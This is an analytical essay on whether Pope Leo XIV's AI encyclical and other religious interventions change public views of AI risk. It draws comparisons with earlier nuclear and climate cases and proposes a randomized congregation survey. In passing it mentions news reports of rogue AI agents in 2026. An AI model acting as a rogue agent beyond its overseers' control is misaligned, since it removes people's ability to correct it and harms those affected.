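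In the same survey, 75 per cent of Republicans thought religion had a positive influence on American life, compared with 38 per cent of Democrats, according to Christianity Daily's *Pew survey finds most Americans view religion as a positive force*. A warning about AI that used a lot of religious language might therefore put off many Democrats who would have accepted the same warning from an engineer.

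### Whether *Magnifica Humanitas* changed anyone's mind

Leo XIV's encyclical on AI attracted public attention. The Associated Press attributed part of the online enthusiasm to a belief, especially among young people, that few leaders take AI's effects seriously. Isabel Thurston, a comedian from Boston, said people had been looking for a response to AI and that Leo was the first world leader in her sphere to give one on this scale. *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (McLellan, 2026) reported that politicians and technology leaders were still endorsing the document three months after publication.

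None of this measures whether anyone changed their mind. A person who shares a joke about the pope may have agreed with him already, and Bill Gates had been discussing the risks of AI long before Leo became pope. No one seems to have published a survey of the same people before and after Leo's encyclical, like the one Maibach and colleagues conducted in 2015.

Such a survey would have trouble finding an effect on fear of extinction anyway, because Leo doesn't discuss extinction in the encyclical. His later advice to take experts' concerns seriously would be a better subject, but he gave it at the end of September 2026, after weeks of news about rogue agents and warnings from AI companies' employees. A poll that found more worry in October than in August could not show how much of the increase was due to the pope.

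Christian reported in September that two Catholic experts thought the Church was already helping to shape the discussion of AI. Both work on AI within the Church or for it, so they know what it has done but also have a reason to think well of it. The companies' behaviour may be better evidence that the Vatican matters, since a company would have little reason to lobby the Vatican if it thought nobody listened. Mint carried Tim Higgins's account of a New York Times report that Anthropic had tried and failed to persuade the Vatican to change its views on whether AI could be conscious. Sam Altman of OpenAI then said publicly that he was uncomfortable with people ascribing "religious force" to AI models. The reported lobbying was about consciousness, though, and doesn't show that the Church has influenced any decision about dangerous systems.

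People also disagreed about what the encyclical meant. ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* (2026) complains that some non-Catholics called it weak while others treated it as a religious ruling against AI. As in 1983, most people encountered a simplified version of a long and qualified document. ChinaTalk also suggests that people cared because the pope, unlike a company, was not trying to sell them anything. This may be right, but it is one writer's impression, not a survey finding.

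Anna Rowlands, who helped present the encyclical, warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) that Americans might reduce it to a drama between Pope Leo and Donald Trump. Nobody seems to have measured whether they did. She also writes in DT Next's *The story of Pope Leo’s ‘landmark’ text on AI technology* that she expected controversy and that one purpose of the text is to encourage debate among people with different views.

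### How far the older cases apply to AI

The nuclear case is the most encouraging for people who want religious bodies in the AI debate. The bishops consulted widely, took definite positions and got serious replies. They also opposed abortion, so neither party could easily claim them. A church that opposed both superintelligence and something that critics of AI companies support might have the same advantage. But the clergy were much more trusted then, and people could see what a nuclear weapon had done to Hiroshima.

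The climate case suggests that timing matters. By 2015 most politically active Americans had already taken a side on climate change, and many judged the pope by whether he agreed with them. Opinion on AI was less divided when Leo wrote. According to a summary of other research published with Pew Research Center's *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*, Republicans and Democrats had become equally concerned about AI in daily life but differed over regulation. A bishop who explains why the danger matters may therefore find listeners in both parties. He is more likely to divide them if he asks for a particular law, especially now that Trump has called the fear of rogue AI a hoax.

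A warning with no policy attached may achieve little. The religious leaders who wrote to Carter avoided detailed proposals, which left officials to decide what the warning meant. The bishops made specific recommendations in 1983 and had to defend them against people who knew more about missiles. Neither approach clearly changed government policy on the main question, although the letter to Carter probably helped bring about a commission to study it.

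The older cases are also nearly all American and mostly Catholic. They are a poor guide to what would happen if a Hindu organisation in India or a group of Nigerian imams campaigned against superintelligence, because politics and the authority of religious leaders differ in those countries.

Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Organisations planning to send material on AI to churches and mosques could choose at random which congregations receive it first, and survey members of all the congregations beforehand and again several months later. They could ask what people know about AI, how dangerous they think it is, whether they have contacted a legislator, and what they think of people who disagree with them. The answers would show whether the material had informed, mobilised or polarised its audience, and the study would cost little more than sending the material to everyone at once.
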